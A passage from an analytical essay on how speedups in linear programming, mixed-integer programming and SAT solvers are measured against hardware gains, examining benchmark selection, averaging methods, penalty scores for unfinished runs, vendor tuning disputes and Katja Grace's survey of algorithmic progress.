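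The choice of instances also lowers Lodi's figure. Version 11.0 solved about 1,240 of the 1,852. If Lodi's 1,734 came from the same collection, the new version failed to solve nearly 500 of them. If these all counted as a speedup of 1 because both versions reached the limit, leaving them out would raise the average from 67.9 to about 360. The rest of the gap to 29,530 would have to come mainly from instances the old version did not finish.

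Bixby fairly calls his own figure "projected". Lodi's is closer to a direct measurement, but it almost certainly understates the gain, because it treats instances that the old version hadn't solved by the time limit as solved at that limit, when they might have taken weeks. Finding the true average, which may not lie between the two figures, would require running a solver from 1991 for years.

Bixby's selection of instances may have raised his figure as well. Bixby started from 2,791 MIPs and removed 559 as easy, 348 as duplicates and 22 because their LPs were too hard. Easy instances tend to have small speedups, since a program that takes one second has little time to save. (His slides give a final count of 1,852 and his article 1,892, while the listed removals leave 1,862. The differences are too small to matter.)

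The doubling times show how far the method changes the comparison with hardware:

| CPLEX versions compared | Instances | Average speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 1997 to 2001 | 677 | 2.3 | 3.3 years |
| MIP, 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | 12 | 1.4 years |
| MIP, 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.71 | 4.5 years |
| MIP, 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), compared directly | 1,734 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
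| MIP, 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), linked | 1,852 | 29,530 | 1.1 years |

The last two rows support opposite conclusions about whether MIP algorithms outpaced Moore's two-year doubling. The algorithms advanced almost twice as fast as transistor counts according to the linked figure, but more slowly according to the direct one.

### From 29,530 to 1.3 million and beyond

In *MIPLIB 2010*, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010) extended the linked CPLEX series to version 12.2 and gave a speedup factor of 55,000. They wrote that this and faster machines together made MIP solving something like 100 million times faster in 20 years, which implies a hardware factor of about 1,800. They warned against concluding that MIPs had become easy. Practitioners often experiment with problems they know to be tractable, so developers tend to tune their programs to instances that are already solvable.

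Gurobi, the solver from Bixby's new company, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0 when it first appeared in 2009, so Bixby extended the series with successive versions of Gurobi. Version 7.0 was 43.2 times as fast as the first. Multiplying 29,530 by 43.2 gives a total speedup of about 1.3 million times since 1991, or a factor of 1.8 a year.

Even the Gurobi part of the chain is uncertain. In his 2012 article Bixby put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2, but in 2017 he gave 9.3 for the same two versions. He may have used a different set of instances, since vendors keep adding to their libraries. Any product that includes this gain changes by almost a factor of two depending on which figure is used.

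In the same talk, Bixby compared solving a MIP with then-current software on a 1991 machine to solving it with 1991 software on a then-current machine. He said the newer software on the older machine would be about 300 times as fast. Dividing the software speedup of 1.3 million by 300 implies that he assumed a hardware speedup of roughly 4,300.

That answer depends on the linked factor. If we replace 29,530 with Lodi's 67.9, the gain from software falls to about 2,900, and the old software on the new machine comes out slightly ahead. Lodi's figure is too low for this purpose, so Bixby may well be right that the new software on the old machine wins, but the margin of 300 is much less certain than it sounds. The test is also hypothetical. A modern solver would not fit a 1991 machine without extensive rewriting, and some of the recent gains may come from using several cores, which the old machine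 did not have.

*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2016), by Dimitris Bertsimas, Angela King and Rahul Mazumder, argues for using MIP in statistics and brought a similar calculation to a wider audience. It multiplies speedups of 29,000 for CPLEX and 20 for Gurobi to get a software speedup of 580,000 between 1991 and 2013. It then multiplies this by a hardware speedup of about 320,000 to get a total of 200 billion. The 450 billion in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* comes from a later version of this calculation.

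The paper's hardware factor comes from the peak speed of the world's fastest supercomputers, which grew largely because builders connected more processors. The paper therefore compares a projected software gain with a hardware gain that almost no user of the software received. The two factors happen to be similar in size, which gives the impression that algorithms and machines advanced about equally, but neither measures the time a statistician would have saved on a particular problem.

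### The best solvers of 2001 and of 2020

Koch and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by comparing two generations of solvers directly and reporting unsolved instances separately. They also used the best result from any solver of the period for each instance, rather than continuing to follow a single vendor. They did this because the three main commercial solvers had taken about the same time on average in earlier tests, but could differ in speed by a factor of 1,000 on individual instances.

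The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0 and Xpress 14, plus MOSEK 3 for LPs. The new solvers were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LPs. All ran with default settings on the same modern desktop computer. The MIP instances came from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems that dates from 1992, and the LPs came mostly from public benchmarks.

Within 24 hours, both generations solved 56 of the 60 LPs and 105 of the 339 MIPs. On these instances, the new solvers were on average about 9 times as fast for LP and 50 times as fast for MIP. The old solvers were not clearly faster on any of them. Several instances that took the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds took the new ones a second or less. One MIP, an airline problem called nw04, took about two seconds with either generation.

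The hardware factor of about 20 given earlier rests on two tests. Koch and colleagues list the individual runs of one, which used a special simplex method for network problems. CPLEX 7.0 averaged 1,146 seconds on the old Pentium III and 55.6 seconds on the modern computer. CPLEX 12.10 averaged 55.8 seconds on the modern computer, so there was no algorithmic progress on these 16 instances in two decades. The developers had apparently not changed this part of the program. When other work kept all the cores of the modern computer busy, the average rose to 121 seconds and the hardware gain fell from about 21-fold to less than tenfold.

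Over the roughly 19 years between the two generations, the factors correspond to these doubling times:

| | Speedup factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| LP algorithms | 9 | 6.0 years |
| Hardware, running the same old code | 20 | 4.4 years |
| MIP algorithms | 50 | 3.4 years |
| Transistor count, if it doubled every two years | about 700 | 2 years |

MIP algorithms improved more than measured machine speed but less than the projected growth in transistors, while LP algorithms improved less than either. Hardware and algorithms together made solving MIPs about 1,000 times faster, somewhat more than the projected growth in transistors. They made solving LPs about 180 times faster, which is less than that growth.

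This comparison does not completely separate hardware from algorithms either. The new solvers could use one thread or eight, whichever was faster, while the old MIP solvers could use only one. Part of the factor of 50 may therefore come from extra cores. That part could count as hardware progress, because older machines lacked the cores, or as algorithmic progress, because programmers had to redesign the search to use them. The hardware factor of 20 excludes the gain from extra cores because it is based on programs that ran on a single thread.

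### Instances that the old solvers could not finish

Koch and colleagues think their averages considerably understate algorithmic progress. Of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 remained unsolved after each old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern machine. (One passage of the paper gives 156, but the 62% beside it matches 149.) The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these instances and solved 123 of them in less than ten minutes. All three new solvers solved 105 of the 149, so the improvement was not due to one exceptional program.

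Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a factor of about 830. Koch and colleagues reject this as an estimate, because the old solvers might have needed two days or a thousand years. It is still a rough minimum for the 149 instances, and it is far above the average of 50, which covers only instances the old software could solve. Those instances tend to have less room for improvement.

Faster hardware would have helped little with the other instances. Only 14 took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times as fast would have brought only those within a two-hour limit. The number of nodes in a MIP search can grow so steeply that even a large constant speedup makes little difference, whereas a good cut may remove most of the nodes. Of the 339 MIPs, the old solvers solved two without branching, and the new ones solved 25.

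Koch and colleagues describe the typical history of a hard instance. Its first solution almost always comes from better algorithms. For some years afterwards, algorithms and hardware both reduce the solving time. Once the instance has become easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. The measured share of algorithms therefore depends on which stage the instances have reached when they are studied, and a collection of hard problems includes many that are about to be solved for the first time.

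The figures may also be too favourable to the new solvers. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that vendors competed fiercely on MIPLIB during the 2010s and tuned their programs to its instances. The team also excluded MIPs that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. Five instances from the 2003 edition remain unsolved after two decades, and Koch and colleagues mention that even runs on 103,680 processor cores only improved the best known answer to one of them. Such instances have no speedup factor, so they are not included in the average.

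Tuning could explain part of the factor of 50, but probably not the 149 instances. Many of the new solvers' techniques, such as detecting symmetry or learning from failed branches, apply to whole classes of problems. The new solvers are also less sensitive to the order in which constraints and variables are listed. In a separate test, Koch and colleagues shuffled this order ten times for each instance, which leaves the mathematics unchanged but can drastically alter the search. By their score, the new solvers on one thread varied about half as much as the old ones.

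### LP on graphics processors

In 2020, LP looked like the weaker example of algorithmic progress, with a ninefold gain and little new theory. Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations at once, seemed unlikely to help. According to Koch and colleagues, no leading LP or MIP solver used them, because GPUs suit calculations on full tables of numbers, while solvers depend on skipping zeros.

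A different kind of LP method has since changed that. In 2021 researchers at Google introduced PDLP, a solver based on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. It keeps a trial solution *x* and a list *y* of prices, one for each constraint, and corrects them in turn. For an LP that minimises *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* = *b* and *x* ≥ 0, the basic step is:

```
x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))
y_new = y + σ(b − A(2·x_new − x))
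```

The first line lowers the cost of the solution at the current prices and replaces negative values with zero. The second line adjusts the price of each constraint that the solution violates. The numbers τ and σ set the size of the corrections. Simplex and barrier methods have to solve systems of equations at every step, but this method only multiplies by the table of coefficients *A*. A GPU can work on many rows of the table at once. However, the method may need many thousands of steps, and it usually gives an approximate answer rather than an exact corner.

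Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang moved the method to GPUs in 2023 with cuPDLP.jl. In 2025, NVIDIA open-sourced cuOpt, a solver that includes a GPU version of PDLP. The approach is most attractive for very large LPs, where solving the equations of a barrier method requires too much computation.

PDLP's gains are difficult to divide between algorithm and machine. Established solvers are usually faster than PDLP on an ordinary processor, especially when the user needs an accurate answer, but they cannot run on a GPU without a redesign. Switching to PDLP alone may therefore make an LP slower to solve, and adding a GPU alone may change nothing, even when doing both makes it much faster.

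## How the choice of cases and averages changes the speedup

The speedups of 67.9 and 29,530 for the same two versions of CPLEX differ mainly because the two studies treated unfinished runs differently. Other choices can matter as much, such as which problems to include, how to average the results, and when to start and end the comparison. Nine MIP instances are enough to test the effect of most of these choices.

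### Four headlines from nine instances

In the nine comparisons by Koch and colleagues, both the solvers and the machine changed, so the speedups combine hardware and software:

| Instance | Old time (seconds) | New time (seconds) | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 | 1.62 | 33 |
| mas76 | 198 | 3.50 | 57 |
| neos-1122047 | 79 | 1.28 | 62 |
| mod011 | 926 | 5.77 | 160 |
| air05 | 440 | 2.11 | 209 |
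| qiu | 1,393 | 1.49 | 935 |
| cap6000 | 268 | 0.10 | 2,680 |
| bell5 | 411 | 0.03 | 13,700 |
| neos1171737 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 43,725 |

One could truthfully report that these MIPs became 209 times faster to solve (the median), 565 times faster (the geometric mean), 6,840 times faster (the ordinary mean) or "up to 43,725 times faster" (the maximum).

The choice of average determines whether algorithms contributed more than hardware. Koch and colleagues put the hardware factor at about 20. Dividing the median speedup by 20 leaves a factor of about 10 for algorithms, which is less than the hardware factor, and dividing the geometric mean by 20 leaves about 28, which is more. Both are legitimate summaries. The geometric mean takes the size of every speedup into account, while the median would still be 209 if bell5 had become a million times faster. The ordinary mean is a poor summary here because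 two instances account for 93% of it.

The maximum has a problem of its own, which is that it tends to rise with the number of cases examined. Suppose someone draws a few of the nine instances at random and reports only the largest speedup. The median result over all possible draws is:

| Instances drawn | Largest speedup found (median) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 209 |
| 2 | 2,680 |
| 3 | 13,700 |
| 5 | 43,725 |

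The solvers are the same in every row. The choice of cases matters even more in larger collections. If speedups followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same centre and spread as these nine, the largest of 100 would typically be around 300,000 and the largest of 1,000 around 2 million. These are rough orders of magnitude, because nine hand-picked cases can't establish the shape of the curve. Even so, an "up to" figure means little unless we know how many cases it was chosen from.

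The choice of solver changes the speedup even on a single instance. The fastest new solver took 3.5 seconds on mas76, but the slowest took 45 seconds on one thread, which cuts the speedup from 57 to 4.4, roughly the ratio of the two processors' clock frequencies. In slides about their study, Koch and colleagues report that on MIPLIB 2017, taking the best solver for each instance solved more instances in two seconds than taking the worst did in four hours.

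The published averages use the best result from each generation, a sensible rule that slightly favours the new solvers. For each MIP, the new generation had six attempts (three solvers, each run with one thread and with eight) and the old generation had two. The best of six attempts will usually beat the best of two even if all the solvers are equally good. If running times varied independently by a typical factor of 2.7 in either direction, this alone would produce an apparent speedup of about two. Attempts by the same solver are far from independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

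### Problems that drew attention because they improved

PCAST's planning problem, with 13 times the algorithmic speedup of LPs as a whole, is close to a maximum of this kind.

People also choose whole fields after seeing the results. Grace calls MIP an important problem, but says it came to attention after the fact because its solvers had improved so much. A researcher who reports every instance in a MIP library has still chosen MIP. Gains can differ greatly even between closely related fields, such as the ninefold gain for LP and the 50-fold gain for MIP.

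Slow progress also leaves fewer records. Grace looked at the University of Nottingham's collection of 48 staff-scheduling benchmarks, with results for 16 algorithms published over nine years. Most combinations of benchmark and algorithm had no result. She had to leave out every benchmark with fewer than two results, although she noted that a single result may only mean that nobody reported a later one.

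Rates of progress differ so much between fields that anyone free to choose among them could support almost any claim about algorithms and Moore's law. Readers who commented on the online announcement of Grace's report suggested several other fields. One comment cites a test in which a web browser from 2012 ran JavaScript programs 134 times as fast as one from 2002 on the same hardware. Another mentions a talk on verifiable computation, which lets one computer check that another did a calculation correctly. The talk described an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years, or a doubling about every two and a half weeks, presumably starting from a method far too slow for anyone to use. By contrast, a comment on data compression argues that spectacular gains are impossible there because information theory limits how far a file can shrink.

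### Leaving out the easy instances

Collections of test problems contain few easy instances to begin with. As Koch and colleagues observe, people rarely submit a problem that a solver handled quickly on the first try. Researchers then remove more of them, and the average rises with the threshold. Here is the effect on the nine instances:

| Instances kept | Number | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
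| All | 9 | 565 |
| Old time at least 100 seconds | 7 | 1,160 |
| Old time at least 300 seconds | 5 | 1,800 |
| Old time at least 1,000 seconds | 2 | 6,400 |

Nobody can time very short runs accurately, which is a good reason to drop some easy instances. In their main comparison, Koch and colleagues counted any time below one second as one second. Under that rule, the speedup on bell5 falls from 13,700 to 411, and the geometric mean of the nine falls from 565 to about 300. They also left out 19 MIPs that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one. With a one-second minimum, none of the 19 could have counted for more than a tenfold speedup. Including them would have lowered the reported average of 50 to between 27 and 39, still above the hardware factor of 20.

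The organisers of MIPLIB 2017 excluded instances from the benchmark that were too easy or too hard. They reduced 5,721 submitted instances to a collection of 1,065, and then to 240 for benchmarking (Bastubbe, Linderoth and colleagues, *MIPLIB 2017*). According to slides by Koch and colleagues, each benchmark instance had to take at least half of the solvers ten seconds or more, and at least one solver had to finish it within four hours.

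The four-hour rule makes sense for ranking solvers, because an instance that none of them can solve doesn't help to rank them. But it excludes problems that solvers couldn't solve in either 2001 or 2017, where no progress is visible. The old solvers' 62% failure rate on the benchmark set therefore applies to problems that modern solvers can solve, and it would probably be lower for a random sample of all the MIPs people want to solve.

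### Putting a number on unfinished runs

Whoever calculates an average has to supply a number for each run that reached the time limit. The simplest choice is the limit itself. Another is a penalty score called PAR, for penalised average runtime. PAR10 counts an unfinished run as ten times the limit, and PAR100 counts it as a hundred times. Koch and colleagues calculated the "speedup" on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set in several ways:

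| Value for an unfinished run | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| Ten times the limit (PAR10) | 226 | 1,647 |
| A hundred times the limit (PAR100) | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The largest figure is 220 times the smallest, although the solvers and the set of instances are the same. With a geometric mean, multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies the speedup by 10 to the power *u*, where *u* is the share of instances on which only the old solvers fail. Each tenfold step multiplies the speedup by about 6 in the one-hour column (*u* ≈ 0.78) and about 5 in the 24-hour column (*u* ≈ 0.69). An experimenter could therefore get a larger speedup by raising the penalty again or adding more instances that the old solvers cannot finish.

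Penalties seem much worse than long time limits, though Koch and colleagues treat both as ways to inflate the result. A run unfinished after 24 hours has taken at least 24 hours, so counting it as 24 hours gives a minimum for that instance. The increase from 37 to 335 therefore reflects what happened in the longer runs. The PAR10 penalty counts the same run as ten days, which nothing in the experiment supports.

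Penalty scores and selected instances led to a public dispute during a conference in 2018. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, had published independent comparisons of solvers for years. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), he recounts that Gurobi used 99 of the 240 MIPLIB instances to claim that its solver was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress. FICO, which makes Xpress, objected in a blog post, *MIP Benchmarking*, that the announcement neither named the selected instances nor gave results for the full set, and that it presented a PAR10 score as a ratio of speeds. FICO had an obvious interest, but Gurobi apologised before the conference ended.

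### Selecting instances that were slow to solve

CPLEX 8.0 was on average 12 times as fast as CPLEX 5.0 over all the MIPs tested, but 528 times as fast over those that had taken version 5.0 more than 27 hours. Much of the difference is surely real, because a good cut can save far more nodes on a hard MIP than on an easy one.

Some of it may be an illusion, however. The old running time is the numerator of the speedup factor, so anyone who selects instances with long old times also tends to select large factors. Suppose two solvers are equally good, but on any instance each takes either 10 or 1,000 seconds, depending on luck. Four outcomes are then equally common:

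| Old solver | New solver | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 0.01 |
| 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 |
| 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 1 |

The geometric mean of all four factors is 1, which is correct because there has been no progress. If we keep only the instances that took the old solver 1,000 seconds, the factors are 100 and 1, and their geometric mean is 10, so the new solver appears ten times as fast. A fairer rule is to keep every instance on which either solver took 1,000 seconds. The factors are then 0.01, 100 and 1, and their geometric mean is again 1.

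Luck affects MIP solvers because the order of the constraints matters, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 44-fold gap between 12 and 528. The largest LPs in the comparison from 1997 to 2001 also had a far larger speedup than the average LP. Those LPs were chosen by size, so unlucky runs of the old solver could not have inflated their speedup.

### The first and last year

Bixby estimated that LP algorithms became 3,300 times faster from 1988 to 2004, which means their speed doubled roughly every 16 months. Slides from Gurobi (2017) suggest that the algorithms barely improved after that. If they had not improved at all, their average doubling time from 1988 to 2017 would be two and a half years. LP algorithms therefore improved faster than Moore's two-year doubling if the comparison ends in 2004, but they would have needed a further sevenfold gain by 2017 to match it.

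The starting year can matter just as much. A MIP comparison that begins in 1999 instead of 1997 leaves out the tenfold jump of 1998.

### Choices that hide progress

Some choices understate algorithmic progress. For example, a time limit hides the largest gains if unfinished runs are counted as taking exactly the limit, with no penalty. If the runs on the nine instances had stopped after 10,000 seconds, the recorded speedup on neos1171737 would have been about 3,700 instead of 43,725, and the geometric mean would have fallen from 565 to 430. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the geometric mean would have been about 320.

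Koch and colleagues point out that people formulate their problems with current solvers in mind, so a collection from 2001 contains few of the kinds of problem that only became solvable later. The makers of Xpress now have an LP with over 200 million variables that takes about an hour and a half to solve. Nobody could have solved an LP of that size in 2001 with standard software and hardware, so it has no speedup factor.

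A recent collection has the opposite fault, since it includes many problems that people posed only because new solvers could handle them. Economists face a similar choice when they decide whether to measure inflation with the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. Neither an old collection nor a recent one is neutral, so it helps to know when each was assembled.

One can also argue for giving hard instances more weight. Solving all nine instances one after another took about 33 hours with the old machine and solvers and takes 19 seconds with the new ones, a speedup of about 6,500. The instance neos1171737 alone accounts for 97% of the old total. For someone who needs all nine answers once, 6,500 is a better summary than the geometric mean of 565. But a planner in 2001 might have solved a problem like nw04 many times a day and never attempted one that took 32 hours. The right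 weights depend on how often people need each answer, which we can't learn from the running times.

### Tuning to public test problems

Tuning to public test problems favours new solvers, because the developers of 2001 could not tune for collections that did not yet exist.

One way Mittelmann has looked for signs of tuning is by keeping 16 of the 65 instances in his LP tests secret. One solver, listed as XOPT, took on average 4.15 times as long as the fastest solver on the 49 public instances, but 6.63 times as long on all 65. This implies that it took roughly 28 times as long as the fastest solver on the secret ones. Another solver, HiGHS, did about equally well on both sets. XOPT's results suggest tuning but don't prove it, because 16 instances are few and may be of a kind that XOPT handles badly.

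Mittelmann shuffles the rows and columns of each MIP instance. In the tests he presented at a conference in 2025, the solver OptVerse averaged 117 seconds and the next fastest, COPT, averaged 133. He later reshuffled the rows and columns and ran the tests again. OptVerse averaged 173 seconds, 48% more than before, while the other four solvers in both tests took between 9% and 24% less time. The developers of OptVerse may have tuned it to the earlier shuffle, although different solver versions could also explain part of the change.

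There is some evidence that tuning to the benchmark instances did not produce most of the 50-fold MIP gain. By 2020, developers had access to the MIPLIB 2010 instances for about a decade, but to the 2017 set for only two or three years. Koch and colleagues nevertheless found no significant difference in speedup between the two sets. The test is weak because both sets were public before the newest solver versions came out.

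It has also become harder to check vendors' claims. After the 2018 dispute, IBM and FICO demanded that Mittelmann remove the results for CPLEX and Xpress. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* notes that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024 and another solver, MindOpt, in December. Gurobi said it withdrew because many of the test sets were too small by current standards and the organisers lacked the time and resources to detect over-tuned solvers, particularly now that developers use machine learning for tuning. Mittelmann's tests no longer cover CPLEX, Xpress or Gurobi, which supply most of the historical evidence on MIP.

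### Grace's survey of six fields

To avoid relying on single examples, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covered SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (mainly MIP) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. On that estimate, algorithmic progress at best matched hardware progress, whereas PCAST claimed that it had "vastly exceeded" hardware progress in many areas.

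The percentages make most sense as shares of the number of doublings. Grace suggests estimating software's contribution by subtracting hardware's from total progress, which works for doublings or chess ratings but not for speedup factors. If hardware became 1,000 times faster, which is about 10 doublings, algorithms with half as many doublings became about 32 times faster, not 500.

The six domains do not equally support the headline range of 50 to 100%. In noisy estimates for chess and Go, about half of the progress came from hardware, and Grace's summary gives an even split for the physics simulations too. MIP solvers roughly doubled in speed every year, faster than hardware, while the time SAT solvers needed fell by only around 10% per year. For factoring she could not separate the two contributions, and for machine learning she mostly had trends in accuracy. The range is therefore a judgment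 about the middle of widely varying results. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence" and notes that nobody had updated the underlying findings since 2013. A commenter on the announcement suspected that Grace had started with the domains where data were easiest to get.

Grace knew that selection could distort her results and proposed some rules to limit this. She preferred competitions to retrospective studies, and problems that people chose early to problems they chose after some progress had been made. She also recommended asking what whoever produced a figure wanted to show.

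Considering motives would have made us suspicious of the planning problem and the physics examples, but we still wouldn't know how much to subtract from the reported speedups. Motives also don't always predict the result. Bixby sold solvers, yet he warned that LP algorithms had stalled.

Choosing the test problems in advance is more effective, since it stops anyone from selecting the ones with the largest speedups afterwards. Because the problems in the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were fixed in this way, we know that five of its MIPs are still unsolved. But if a committee picks problems because current solvers are slow on them, it will include some on which those solvers were slow only by chance, which will make later solvers look better than they are. Developers can also tune their solvers for the problems once they are public.

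Competitions have the advantage of common rules and deadlines, but their organisers still choose the instances. Grace worried that organisers of the SAT competition might reuse an instance the next year if they expected it to remain suitably difficult. People also hold competitions mainly in fields where they care about progress and can measure it. Grace expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than others, particularly when developers use the measurements as targets.

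The rules can greatly reduce bias within a field, as the 13-fold gap between the planning problem and LPs in general suggests, but they do little about bias in the choice of field. Grace therefore advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic rather than representative. If her sample does overstate algorithmic progress, and its algorithms still gained no more than hardware overall, algorithms in a typical field probably gained less than hardware.

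### Questions to ask of a quoted speedup

A bullet point in Mittelmann's slides puts the "historic" speedup for MIP at one trillion. Before comparing a figure like that with Moore's law, a reader could ask:

- Does it cover algorithms alone, or hardware as well?
- How many problems did the author examine, and did anyone choose this one, or this field, after seeing the results?
- Is it a median, a geometric mean, an ordinary mean or a maximum?
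- Which instances did the author drop as too easy or too hard, and what number stands in for an unfinished run?
- Did the author select instances because the old program was slow on them?
- Would the answer change if the comparison started or ended five years earlier or later?
- Could the developers of the new program have tuned it to these problems?
- What was the author trying to show?

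## SAT solving and factoring: competitions, reruns and records

Researchers have better data on SAT than on most problems. Solvers have run in regular competitions since 2002, with the same rules and machines for all entrants each time, and the organisers publish the running times. Other researchers have rerun old solvers on modern machines, and one team also ran modern solvers on a machine from 1999. For factoring, which means splitting a large number into primes, researchers have little more than a list of records.

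### Backtracking and clause learning

In the early 1990s the leading SAT solvers used backtracking search. A formula consists of clauses, such as "(not *a* or *b*)", and every clause must be true. The solver picks a variable, sets it to true or false and works out what follows. If it sets *a* to true, the example clause forces *b* to be true. When the forced values contradict each other, the solver returns to its latest choice and tries the other value.

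Backtracking wastes effort because the solver keeps no record of why a choice failed. Suppose a formula contains "(not *a* or not *d* or *e*)" and "(not *a* or not *d* or not *e*)", and the solver sets *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to true in that order. The two clauses now require *e* to be both true and false. The solver changes *d* to false, but after it later changes *b* or *c*, it may try *d* = true again and reach the same contradiction. With 30 irrelevant variables between *a* and *d*, this could happen about a billion times.

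A clause-learning solver analyses the contradiction, finds that only *a* and *d* caused it, and adds the clause "(not *a* or not *d*)" to the formula. The new clause excludes no solutions because it follows from the two original clauses. The solver then sets *d* to false as soon as *a* is true, whatever the values of *b* and *c*.

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces clause learning to Grasp, a solver from the mid-1990s. Chaff followed in 2001 with a faster way to detect forced values and a quick rule for choosing the next variable. In 2005, a solver that simplified the formula before the search won the competition by a wide margin, and from 2009 some winners also simplified it during the search.

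### Instances that returned to the competition

Competition organisers reuse some instances, so one can compare the best times on the same problem in different years. Grace did this for the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver finished. For each one she divided the fastest later time by the fastest earlier time, and then took the ordinary mean of these ratios:

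| Competitions | Instances | Mean ratio of later to earlier time | Annual fall in time | Doubling time for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2009 | 138 | 0.75 | 13% | 4.8 years |
| 2009 to 2011 | 51 | 0.41 | 36% | 1.6 years |
| All pairs | 189 | 0.65 | 19% | 3.2 years |

The organisers used the same machines in 2007 and 2009. In 2011 they switched to newer processors with a slightly lower clock frequency, four times the cache and 16 times the memory. Grace doubts that the new hardware explains why progress almost tripled.

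Solving time fell by 19% a year, so speed grew by about 24% a year. Single processors improved by about 23% a year after 2004, and more slowly later, so SAT algorithms at least kept pace with them but fell short of the 41% a year that Moore's two-year doubling requires. The overall figure is weighted towards the slower period, which supplied most of the instances. Multiplying the ratios for the two periods instead gives a fall of about 26% a year, or growth in speed of 34%, which is still below 41%.

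Grace's summary puts the improvement at 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, which is a lower range than in her own tables. The summary does not explain the difference. Its range would fit the easier of the 189 instances. Solving times fell by 9% a year for instances that had taken less than a second, 14% for those that had taken up to 100 seconds, and 24% for the rest. For randomly generated formulas, the tables show annual falls of 12% and 29% at two levels of difficulty. The tables are the better guide because they show how many instances each figure is based on.

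Even the tables probably understate progress. Grace points out that her method gives too much weight to instances solved unusually quickly by luck in the first year. In the earlier example of two equally good solvers whose running times depend on luck, the ordinary mean of new time divided by old is about 25, so the new solver appears about 25 times slower.

Even without luck, the ordinary mean understates the typical gain. Grace found that the ratios were spread almost evenly between zero and one, with a few instances taking much longer than before. An even spread has an ordinary mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of about 0.37, which correspond to speedups of 2 and 2.7.

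Tuning could have had the opposite effect, because developers could study the published instances before the next competition. Grace thinks this mattered little, since progress was faster on random formulas, which the organisers generate afresh every year. Her tables show faster progress only on the harder random formulas, where times fell by 29% a year, compared with 19% for repeated instances. On the easier random formulas, times fell by 12% a year.

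### Instances picked to show progress

Grace also reproduced running times that João Marques-Silva, one of the two researchers who developed Grasp, had collected to illustrate how fast SAT solvers were improving. Six of his seven instances, with times in seconds, were:

| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 40.66 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
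| pret150_25 | over 3,000 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.90 |
| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

The time to solve pret150_25 fell by a factor of at least 300,000 in seven years, so speed doubled at least every five months. At the rate seen on the repeated competition instances, the speedup over seven years would have been about 4.5-fold.

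Selection explains only part of this contrast. Clause learning arrived during the period Marques-Silva covers, and most of the drop on pret150_25 came between 1994 and 1996, when Grasp appeared. By 2007 clause learning was standard, so Grace's competition data cannot contain a jump of that kind. The four columns may also come from different machines, so faster hardware may account for some of the gain.

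Marques-Silva later ran solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine instances with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The 1994 solver solved two of them, Chaff solved six and a 2008 solver solved seven. On the instance 4pipe_4_ooo, Chaff took 17 seconds and the 2008 solver took 45. Instances in this collection usually went from unsolved to solved in a modest time in a single step, and later solvers improved little on that time. The two sets of measurements also differ. A 1994 solver took 1,805 seconds on bf1355-638 in the earlier set and 311 seconds in the later one, perhaps because Marques-Silva used a different program or machine.

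### New solvers on a machine from 1999

Fichte and colleagues tested new SAT solvers on an old machine and old solvers on a new one, the time-leap comparison that Bixby could only estimate for MIP. They gave each solver 900 seconds for each of 200 instances. In the 2020 version of their paper, three new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 solved 106, 98 and 77 instances, and three old solvers on a machine from 2019 solved 93, 76 and 71. The new solvers on the old machine therefore solved slightly more instances.

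But some of the old solvers' answers were wrong, and Fichte and colleagues had not checked the answers in that version. Biere and colleagues, who call the experiment "bogus", found that a version of Chaff reported within 0.1 seconds, without trying a single value, that a formula with no solution was satisfiable. Grasp gave the same wrong answer. Biere and colleagues also found nine other discrepancies among the old solvers' results on the new machine.

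In an extended version, Fichte and colleagues checked whether each answer was right and replaced two of the three old solvers, including Grasp. The best result for each combination changed as follows:

| | Old solver, old machine | Old solver, new machine | New solver, old machine | New solver, new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 version | 73 | 93 | 106 | 195 |
| Checked version | 43 | 105 | 105 | 188 |

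Biere and colleagues expected that removing the wrong answers would make the new software look much better. In the checked version, however, the best new solver on the old machine and the best old solver on the new machine both solve 105 instances, because the replacement solvers include a stronger one, Forklift from 2003. The averages are also closer than before, at 92 instances for the new software and 91 for the old.

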